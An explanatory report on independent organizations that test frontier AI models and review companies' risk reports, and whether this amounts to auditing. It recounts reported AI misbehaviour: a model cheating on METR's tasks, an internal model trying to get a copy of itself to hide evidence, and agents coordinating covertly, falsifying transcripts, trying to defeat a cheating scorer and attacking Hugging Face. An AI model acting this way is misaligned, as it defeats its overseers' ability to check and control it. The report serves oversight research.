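# Independent Research Organizations as De Facto Auditors of Frontier AI Companies

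## Who tests frontier AI companies from outside, and when is testing an audit?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Much of what the public knows about the dangers of these models comes from the companies that sell them. Since about 2023, a handful of outside organizations, most of them small nonprofits, have also tested the models, read some of the companies' internal safety documents and published what they found. Newspapers often call these organizations AI auditors, but no law gives them that role, and METR, one of the best known, has explicitly said that it was not an auditor.

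An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In June 2026, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) ran one on Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model then awaiting release. METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks. Based on the results, some background on earlier models and a little information from Anthropic, METR (2026) judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. But the model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR did not have enough sufficiently hard tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities.

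Red-teaming is more hostile, because the tester tries to make a model or a safeguard fail in order to find weaknesses. According to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, a METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) and found several new vulnerabilities. A risk report is the company's own written assessment of the dangers its models pose and the safeguards it relies on, which an outside evaluator can then check.

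Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work, often before releasing it to the public. Some dangers can arise before release, so testing the finished product comes too late for them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two examples. A model with goals its developers did not intend might start running copies of itself inside the company without permission, or it might tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo also cites a recent case in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The problem arose much earlier in development than the final version, which is what outsiders used to test.

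### The organizations

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit under its present name in December 2023. It studies the most advanced agents to learn, in its words, "whether their developers are on track to lose control of them." For years it mostly measured what agents can do. More recently it has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone would notice. METR has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

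Redwood Research, also a nonprofit, works on the risk that AI systems will deliberately act against their developers. It specializes in "AI control," protocols that should catch or contain an agent even if it is trying to deceive its overseers. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR staff members investigated the Hugging Face hack and published a joint report in August 2026. Redwood's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* lists the report among the organization's main work.

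Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how models behave in areas such as rogue agents, child safety and manipulation, and builds open tools for other researchers to do the same. In November 2026 it agreed to a six-week pilot inside OpenAI, where its staff will examine the company's own tests for deception and similar faults. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* warns that this access is not comparable to an employee's.

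SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests whether a model could help someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen. Palisade Research, another nonprofit, stages demonstrations of alarming behavior, such as hacking or resisting shutdown, mostly with models that any customer can use.

Unlike the other organizations on this list, AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, does little testing. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit think tank in January 2026 to work out what audits of frontier AI companies should look like and to get companies to accept them. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that "We're not trying to be the auditors exactly," although the institute plans some pilot audits.

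Older descriptions of Apollo Research as a nonprofit are out of date. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. It has outside investors and a separate team that builds products, starting with software to monitor AI agents. Its research specialty is scheming. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this work as finding out whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control.

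Two more companies do this work. Goodfire, a startup that studies the inner workings of models, is one of the four assessors that OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named in November 2026, along with Apollo, METR and Transluce. The consulting firm Accenture will evaluate and red-team Anthropic's models through its AI business, Faculty, under an agreement that the two companies announced in September 2026. Two public bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have also tested models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers fixed before releasing the models.

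### What would make the testing an audit

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith et al., 2023) uses "external scrutiny" to cover auditing, evaluation, red-teaming and any other research that outsiders do on a company's models. An audit is one narrow kind of scrutiny. In ordinary use, it means that a qualified party systematically examines an organization's records, activities and claims, then tells others whether the claims are accurate or whether the organization meets a standard.

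Brundage and colleagues, whose paper has more than 40 authors from the evaluators, universities and think tanks, applied that idea to AI. They define frontier AI auditing as an outside party rigorously checking whether a developer's safety and security claims are true, and assessing the developer's systems and conduct against the standards that apply. Both must be based on "deep, secure access to non-public information." The definition has four parts: a third party, something to check, inside access, and the company as a whole as the subject.

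In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with a section on automated R&D, the danger that AI systems take over AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's ability to manage it. METR reviewed that section and agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for this danger (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

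METR is plausibly a third party. Evaluators themselves want third parties to have more than separate ownership. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), over 100 signatories ask that evaluation organizations have no other significant business with frontier AI companies and take no payment that depends on what they find. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, but it uses free access to their models, and critics have raised concerns about personal ties between its staff and the companies.

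Anthropic had also made a written claim that could be checked, that risk was low. Testing such a claim is what distinguishes an audit from a plain evaluation. Running a model on 38 software tasks produces a measurement, which becomes audit evidence only when someone compares it with a statement it could prove false. Still, the standard in this case was largely Anthropic's own, since the company wrote the claim under review, whereas an accountant applies rules that the client did not write. Brundage and colleagues concede that auditing needs a meaningful set of standards and strong incentives to comply with them, and such standards are still new for frontier AI. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues went further and suggested that outside scrutinizers "might be better understood as scientists rather than auditors," because their job is to discover what a model can do, with no settled best practice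 to compare it against.

The review does well on access. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other data that the public cannot see. By contrast, Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside testers could only send a model questions and read its answers, as a paying customer can. The argument for deeper access is that the public record leaves out important information. Anthropic makes a version of this argument in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the material to outsiders who report their conclusions.

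Under that arrangement, Anthropic could remove non-public information from what METR wrote. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study of how far AI is speeding up research at the company, discloses that Anthropic's redactions removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to trust it for the steps in between, much as shareholders trust an accountant who has seen the books. Unlike accountants, however, METR does not work under a regulator.

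The review is weakest as a picture of the whole company, because it covered only one section of one report and models as they stood on one day. Brundage and colleagues worry about what they call an abstraction error, in which someone examines one component and draws a conclusion about the entire system. A model might pass every test while the company stores it carelessly or ignores alarms from its own monitoring software. They therefore want auditors to examine a company's digital systems, its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions, and to include models the company never releases.

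Brundage and colleagues give two answers in the same paper to whether METR's work on Anthropic's reports counts as an audit. They write that frontier AI auditing as they define it "does not yet exist." A page later, they count an earlier METR review, of a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance. The two statements are compatible if the definition describes a mature practice and the lowest level describes a first attempt at it. But "audit" then has both a strict and a lenient sense, and people who read the word in a headline are unlikely to know which is meant.

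### The 2023 tests of GPT-4 and Claude

The confusion goes back to the first well-known tests of this type. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave ARC Evals early access to test whether the model could act dangerously on its own by acquiring resources and copying itself. OpenAI reported in its system card, a document on the model's properties and risks, that GPT-4 was ineffective at this in the preliminary tests. ARC Evals ran similar tests on Anthropic's Claude. The arrangement looked like an inspection because outsiders checked a powerful product for a specific danger before the company put it on sale.

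In a 2024 post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It called its tests of those models "informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations," and gave three reasons.

One was that ARC Evals worked under non-disclosure agreements, so it had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. Another was that nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform the decision to release, so the company could have responded to an alarming result however it liked.

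The remaining reason is too little access. OpenAI's system card, which METR quotes at length, describes the limits. ARC Evals saw several early versions of GPT-4 but never the one that OpenAI released. The released version had improvements, such as the ability to handle longer texts, that were directly relevant to some of the earlier versions' weaknesses. ARC Evals also could not fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on examples of a particular task. A model that fails at a task may succeed after such training, so a failure without it is weak evidence that the ability is out of reach. According to the card, ARC would need to test the final version, with its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the risks of the model as launched.

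The 2023 tests mostly fall short of the four-part definition. ARC Evals was a third party, but it had little to check, because it was exploring what the models could do and no company had yet published a detailed case for its models' safety. Its access was shallow, and it examined only two models, not how OpenAI or Anthropic ran their affairs. METR's reasons also show a gap in the short definition. A tester could meet all four parts and still be of no use to the public if it couldn't disclose its findings or if they changed nothing.

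METR's reviews in 2026 largely answer the complaints about secrecy and access, but they do less to answer the complaint about consequences. METR did not publish its judgment on the models of July 15 until November 5, too late to affect Anthropic's decisions in July.

### Why people call them auditors anyway

METR wrote in a 2024 post that its top priority was the science of evaluation, and that it could succeed at that without being an auditor. Governments, company teams or other organizations might use its methods instead. Whether METR took on auditing itself would depend partly on whether governments required access and whether companies offered it.

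In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the industry improve its models more slowly and that outside evaluators work inside the companies so that others could verify the slowdown. Krywko observed in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that "AI auditors" were taking on this responsibility while no standard existed for a rigorous audit. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, used the more careful term "third-party evaluators" for the same groups. The companies' own language is also loose. Anthropic and others signed a White House accord promising to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators," so a company can keep its promise without commissioning an audit.

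The deeper reason is that frontier AI companies have no official auditor. AVERI was founded on the idea that AI companies should not "grade their own homework," as Fortune (2026) put it when the organization launched, and few people outside the companies would disagree. But *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the White House prefers that the industry police itself and that few in Washington expect Congress to act soon. State laws that will require audits have yet to take effect. Until they do, the closest thing to an auditor is whichever outside organization a company agrees to let in. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies were doing was good, "but it's only based on their goodwill and I don't think that's sufficient."

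## How do evaluators test a model before release and review a company's risk report?

A pre-release evaluation begins with an agreement about what the evaluator may see and publish. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's text before publication (METR, 2026). METR's informal understanding was that they would check for confidential information and leave its conclusions alone, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability."

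METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement before Anthropic released the model on September 22, 2026. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit. METR then signed off on the final text, which appeared in the model's system card.

### From access to transcripts

The company then gives the evaluator access to the model, usually through an API, which lets outside software send the model text and receive its answers while the model stays on the company's computers. METR got the final version of Sol and also a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safety restrictions. Such a version is useful because evaluators can't tell whether a model that refuses a task could have done it. OpenAI also let METR read Sol's raw chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers, and updated its answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR risk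 study. In 2023, by contrast, METR's predecessor did not get the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released.

METR had API access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days. Its account of the Sol evaluation does not give the time allowed.

Next, the evaluator tries to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. A language model only produces text, so to do software work it needs a harness, a program that runs the commands the model writes, shows it the results and lets it try again. METR's own harness follows a common pattern called ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. OpenAI also sent METR a guide to setting up the harness for Codex, its coding agent. Mistakes at this stage, such as a clumsy harness or a confusing prompt, tend to make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is, and ten days leaves little time to find them.

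Evaluators then test the model on tasks. METR ran Sol on its standard suite of software tasks. For Opus 5.5, METR chose five tasks to help determine whether using the model now would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already dramatically accelerated that research while Anthropic was developing the model. One task was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another tested conceptual reasoning with a dataset of rated arguments.

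A score can mislead, so evaluators also examine transcripts of what the model wrote and did. This changed the whole result for Sol. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested on its ReAct harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, to get a better score. On one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests METR would use to grade its final work. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

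Evaluators can also learn from how a model fails. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, it saw the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions and, on an open-ended research task, make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. A pass rate would not have shown either weakness, and both are important for judging whether a model could run a research project alone.

### The time horizon

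METR's best-known measure of a model's ability is the 50% time horizon. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, runs the model on the tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of the tasks that take a person 15 minutes, 75% of the one-hour tasks, 50% of the four-hour tasks and 25% of the 16-hour tasks. Its 50% time horizon is four hours. A curve that fits these points is

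P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon (here four hours), and k, about 0.79 in this example, controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the chance of success reaches 80% only for tasks of about 42 minutes. Someone who needs the model to succeed four times out of five can therefore trust it with much less than the headline figure suggests.

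The gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons can be wider in practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it again found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Recent growth has been faster. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026) that month, estimated that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper, doubling about every three and a half months. The same author complained that people overstate the precision of the measurements and misread what they mean. The hours in a four-hour horizon describe how long a task takes a human, not how long a model can work alone, and the model may finish the task much sooner.

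The measure is less reliable for the newest models. Few of METR's tasks are long enough to challenge them, so a handful of results can change the estimate substantially. METR calculated Sol's 50% horizon in three ways, each treating the runs in which Sol had cheated differently.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
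| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. The difficulty of measurement extends beyond one model that cheats. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study of public models published in November, concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

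Critics have also questioned the tasks. METR drew 97 tasks for its benchmark from a collection called HCAST. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST have public solutions. Models have almost certainly seen those solutions in training, which could inflate their scores. METR acknowledges the 34% figure, but it is unclear how many of the tasks with public solutions are among the 97.

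Even a perfectly measured time horizon would leave out most of what people mean by safety. It measures the difficulty of the software tasks a model can do when asked, not whether the model would deceive its users or whether the company would notice. A short horizon is somewhat reassuring, because a model that usually fails at day-long projects would probably also fail at a harmful project of that length. A longer horizon provides less of this reassurance, but it does not by itself make a model dangerous.

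### What METR concluded about Sol and Opus 5.5

METR did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. Because its own measurement was so uncertain, METR based this judgment on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion may well be right, but much of the evidence for it came from OpenAI, which developed the model.

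Sol cheated and concealed misbehavior, and OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found this partly reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI was catching and reporting such overt faults, it would probably catch worse ones, such as a systematic pursuit of power. METR gave some credit to OpenAI's decision not to train on the chain of thought, because such training could teach a model to keep its intentions out of its chain of thought.

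The weakness in this argument is that catching clumsy misbehavior is not much evidence that a company would catch skillful misbehavior. METR wrote that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. A well-behaved model and one that hides its faults well would look alike in this kind of test. METR said that ruling out the second possibility would require deep access to the company's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release evaluation does not provide.

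The clearest public assessment of Opus 5.5 comes from Anthropic itself. Its *System Card* (2026) judged the model's AI research abilities to be equal to or slightly above those of Claude Mythos 5.1, and "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers." Anthropic's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. The company added that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination."

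That is a modest claim. METR said it had not set out to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and had not assessed the model's alignment, meaning whether the model's aims match what its developers intend. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), mentions the testing by METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, and in the next sentence praises the model's results on Anthropic's own alignment test. A quick reader could easily conclude that METR had endorsed those results.

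### Which models get tested

METR's public list of evaluation reports has 15 entries, from the 2023 tests of GPT-4 and Claude to the September 2026 evaluation of Opus 5.5. Of the 12 that METR marks as partnerships with a developer, seven cover only OpenAI's models, three cover only Anthropic's, and two cover both. The other three reports cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested on its own initiative and without company involvement.

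Google and Meta do not appear on the list. Neither does a report on any xAI model, although METR says that xAI has given it access and free use of its models. The list leaves out METR's evaluations of Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, but adding them would only increase Anthropic's share. A company that doesn't want a pre-release evaluation can choose not to arrange one.

In 2025, METR's evaluations had to keep pace with product launches. METR published six partnership reports between the end of January and mid-November, and those on Claude 3.7 and on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini came out only 12 days apart. For the last of the six, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR handled this pace by asking what had changed since its GPT-5 evaluation instead of judging the model from scratch. This shortcut depends on each new model being only a small step beyond the last. METR found no changes critical to risk in the model's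 design or training incentives, estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and called the model a low-risk incremental improvement.

By September 2026, METR still had little time for testing but was getting more information. It had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, as it had with Opus 5.5. METR could see the model's reasoning in its tests, and Anthropic also provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of the team that tracks AI research abilities (METR, 2026). METR described its own tests as a complement to this material. Its evaluations used to consist mostly of running tasks, but now they consist mostly of weighing evidence that the company supplies. This lets METR assess far more in two weeks, but it has to trust many numbers it did not produce.

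### Reviewing a company's risk report

A pre-release evaluation covers one model at one point in time. In January 2025, METR argued that such testing was not an adequate framework for managing AI risk. A risk report also covers the models a company uses internally, and the outside reviewer looks for flaws in the company's argument that the risk is low.

In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot risk report with an internal review and an outside one. Anthropic described the report as practice for future obligations under its own safety policy. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. METR did the outside review and agreed with this conclusion. According to its *Review of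 the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read redacted and unredacted drafts and other internal materials, sent the company written questions and interviewed staff.

Later reviews were more critical. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, using a version that Anthropic shared on March 3, 2026. METR published its findings nine days later. It found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but that the reasoning was weak in multiple places. METR's main disagreement was about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. If Opus 4.6 behaved well because it suspected a test, Anthropic's alignment assessment might miss behavior that would appear in real use.

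In May METR reviewed the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) published two versions of the review, the original and an update that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. One advantage of reviewing an argument is that a company can add missing evidence or withdraw a claim within a few weeks, while it cannot easily fix a released model in that time.

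### The misalignment review of October 20, 2026

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, covered the period up to July 15. In it, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low," up from "very low," as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported. Misalignment here means that a model has aims or tendencies its developers did not intend.

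Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its case from eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Another is that they are very unlikely to be severely misaligned across most situations in a way Anthropic has not noticed. To support this second claim, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the training it actually used, and tests of the finished models. Other claims concern safeguards, such as monitoring, that should limit the harm if a model is misaligned. Anthropic also concedes limitations, including that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, which METR complained about in March.

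In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were still limited, and they were much less persuaded by the arguments based on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and they were not confident that a higher risk would have come to light if one existed. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. The public could not have reached this last finding, which is a good argument for outside review.

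The terms were restrictive. Jurkovic and colleagues described the review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the report. Such a reviewer can spot a gap in the reasoning, or a worrying example that the public will not see, but cannot check whether the monitoring works as the company describes it. Anthropic could also veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it made no redactions. The reviewers say that Anthropic's feedback led them to clarify some wording and improve part of their methodology, but not to change any of their conclusions. The publication of such a critical review shows that Anthropic does not use its veto to hide all bad news, but readers would probably never learn of a review that a company had stopped.

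METR expected later work to have different terms. Two weeks afterward, METR's review of the automated R&D section and its companion study of research at Anthropic drew on much more non-public data.

A verdict that depends on a model's limited abilities soon goes out of date. By October 20, METR had already tested a stronger model. On September 23, it recorded that Claude Mythos 5.2, then unreleased, was a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results (METR, 2026). METR was uncertain but thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Its summary came out on November 9, the day Anthropic released the model.

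## What have evaluators learned from working inside the companies?

Besides its released models, a frontier AI company runs unreleased models, large numbers of agents doing its own work, and software meant to raise an alarm when one of them misbehaves. Outsiders rarely see any of this, but METR got a substantial look three times in 2026: at four companies in February and March, at OpenAI after its agents attacked another company in July, and at Anthropic from August to October.

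### Could agents inside the companies go rogue?

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how the pace of progress was changing. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16. METR tied it to a set period instead of a product launch so that it could look at each company as a whole and repeat the assessment periodically.

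METR concentrated on the danger of a rogue deployment, its term for a set of agents that run on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. To judge whether that could happen, METR used the detective's test of means, motive and opportunity.

Means are the harmful actions the agents can take. An evaluator can learn a good deal about these by testing a model from outside the company. Motive is whether agents might attempt such actions. A strong tendency to chase a good score may be enough, even without a grand plan. Opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed given the company's safeguards. To assess this, an outsider depends almost entirely on the company, because nobody else knows how closely it watches its agents.

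METR set out six key facts under these headings, drawing on its own tests of internal and public models, what the companies told it, and published documents such as system cards. It also used the results of a separate project that an Anthropic employee had started, in which a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems.

METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. This was a tentative judgment about what the agents could have done. The question of motive was less hypothetical because, according to The Decoder, METR documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehavior across all the major AI companies.

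As in METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment case, this conclusion is reassuring because the agents had limited ability. But METR predicted that the plausible robustness of rogue deployments would increase substantially within months, and it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the final text, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

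The companies kept a good deal of control in other ways. Any participant could leave silently before it approved the release of its information, so a company could have read METR's private report about itself, disliked it and withdrawn without the public knowing it had taken part. METR disclosed redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that companies removed some interesting supporting details that the published text does not flag.

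METR acknowledged that its work relies on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller judgment calls. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to a redaction. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

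METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing it disclosed suggests they are wrong. But it chose not to compare the four companies, even though it had information on how each one monitors its agents. Customers, regulators and prospective employees would very much like to know which company does this worst.

### The Hugging Face incident

Two months later, OpenAI's agents did something close to what METR had described. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was working with Hugging Face on a security incident during a model evaluation. On July 29, it added that METR and Redwood Research were helping with an outside assessment of the models' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

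OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests hacking. Each task gives an agent a known flaw in a piece of software, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, which makes those tasks impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days, and intended each to work alone.

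About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and used it as a message board. Between July 8 and July 13 they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received perfect scores, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. The agents spent the next several days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI was not using, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

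Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents mostly already had the answers and were looking for a way to make their cheating appear legitimate. In July, The Decoder had instead summarized OpenAI's disclosure as agents breaking in to steal the solutions to a benchmark.

The transcripts also showed how the agents organized themselves. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the newer agent. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human and found none, though between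 three and six briefly considered it.

OpenAI had some warning. It says agents first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on June 26 and were already leaving messages for each other there. On July 4 their activity caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some evaluations, replaced the affected system with a fresh copy and approved a restart on July 7, but agents were communicating again by the next day.

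### Six days at OpenAI

The three investigators, one of them a Redwood employee on contract to METR, agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did, why they did it, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the benchmark itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question.

A day earlier, METR had published its own proposal for investigating such incidents. The Decoder reported that METR wanted investigators to find out what motives drove the misbehavior and how training and deployment had produced them. The agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' reasoning but excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the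 company's own investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat, so the outsiders could not assess the decision to restart on July 7.

The original plan allowed about two days on site. The investigators began with around 80 transcripts, received about 200 more, and got the full record of the message board late on the last day. In their first draft, they told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and another two in the middle of the month, bringing the total to six days.

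The extra visits changed the findings considerably. On the second visit, Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of messages, identified 15 that concerned the attack, and could trace only three to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI had selected the transcripts it provided by searching for signs of intrusion. After repeating the check on a larger scale, it estimated that those transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity. It then ran a simpler, broader search and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

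With roughly 1,300 transcripts, the investigators sampled 100 messages and found the exact action that wrote 93 of them. They matched six more to a particular agent. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They didn't discover until this third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the public report would have been based on a minority of the evidence and would have lacked one of its most alarming findings.

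The investigators could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either. That may be sensible security, but it meant that nobody outside could run the model again under slightly different conditions, which is the most direct way to find out what caused the behavior. The investigators also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset.

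Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the small chunks of text that a language model processes), so the three investigators could read only a small fraction of them in six days. They gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators spot-checked what they could, but they had to rely substantially on the AI's judgment.

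The AI analysts made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported made-up differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the AI analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern.

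Sol had also taken part in the incident, making up about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no case of Sol lying in its analysis, but they could not rule it out and were not confident they would have caught it. They thought reading so many transcripts of agents working together might have made collusion more salient to the model. For now this is probably a smaller problem than the ordinary errors, but it would be a serious flaw in an investigation of agents that really were trying to protect one another.

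Other uncertainties came from the records themselves. At least 96 transcripts, more than 7% of the total, contained falsified entries. The ones the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but more skillful falsification would have been harder to find. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board's records, but they could not rule it out, because agents had obtained administrator powers over the system that stored those records by July 19, and OpenAI copied them on July 20. The investigators also found few attempts to deceive humans, but they warned that their searches could have missed clearer cases, especially if there were only a handful.

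The search could account for 99 of 100 sampled messages, which is good evidence for the number of agents and the scale of their cooperation. The agents' reasons are less certain because the evidence for them comes from chains of thought that an AI analyst selected and often summarized.

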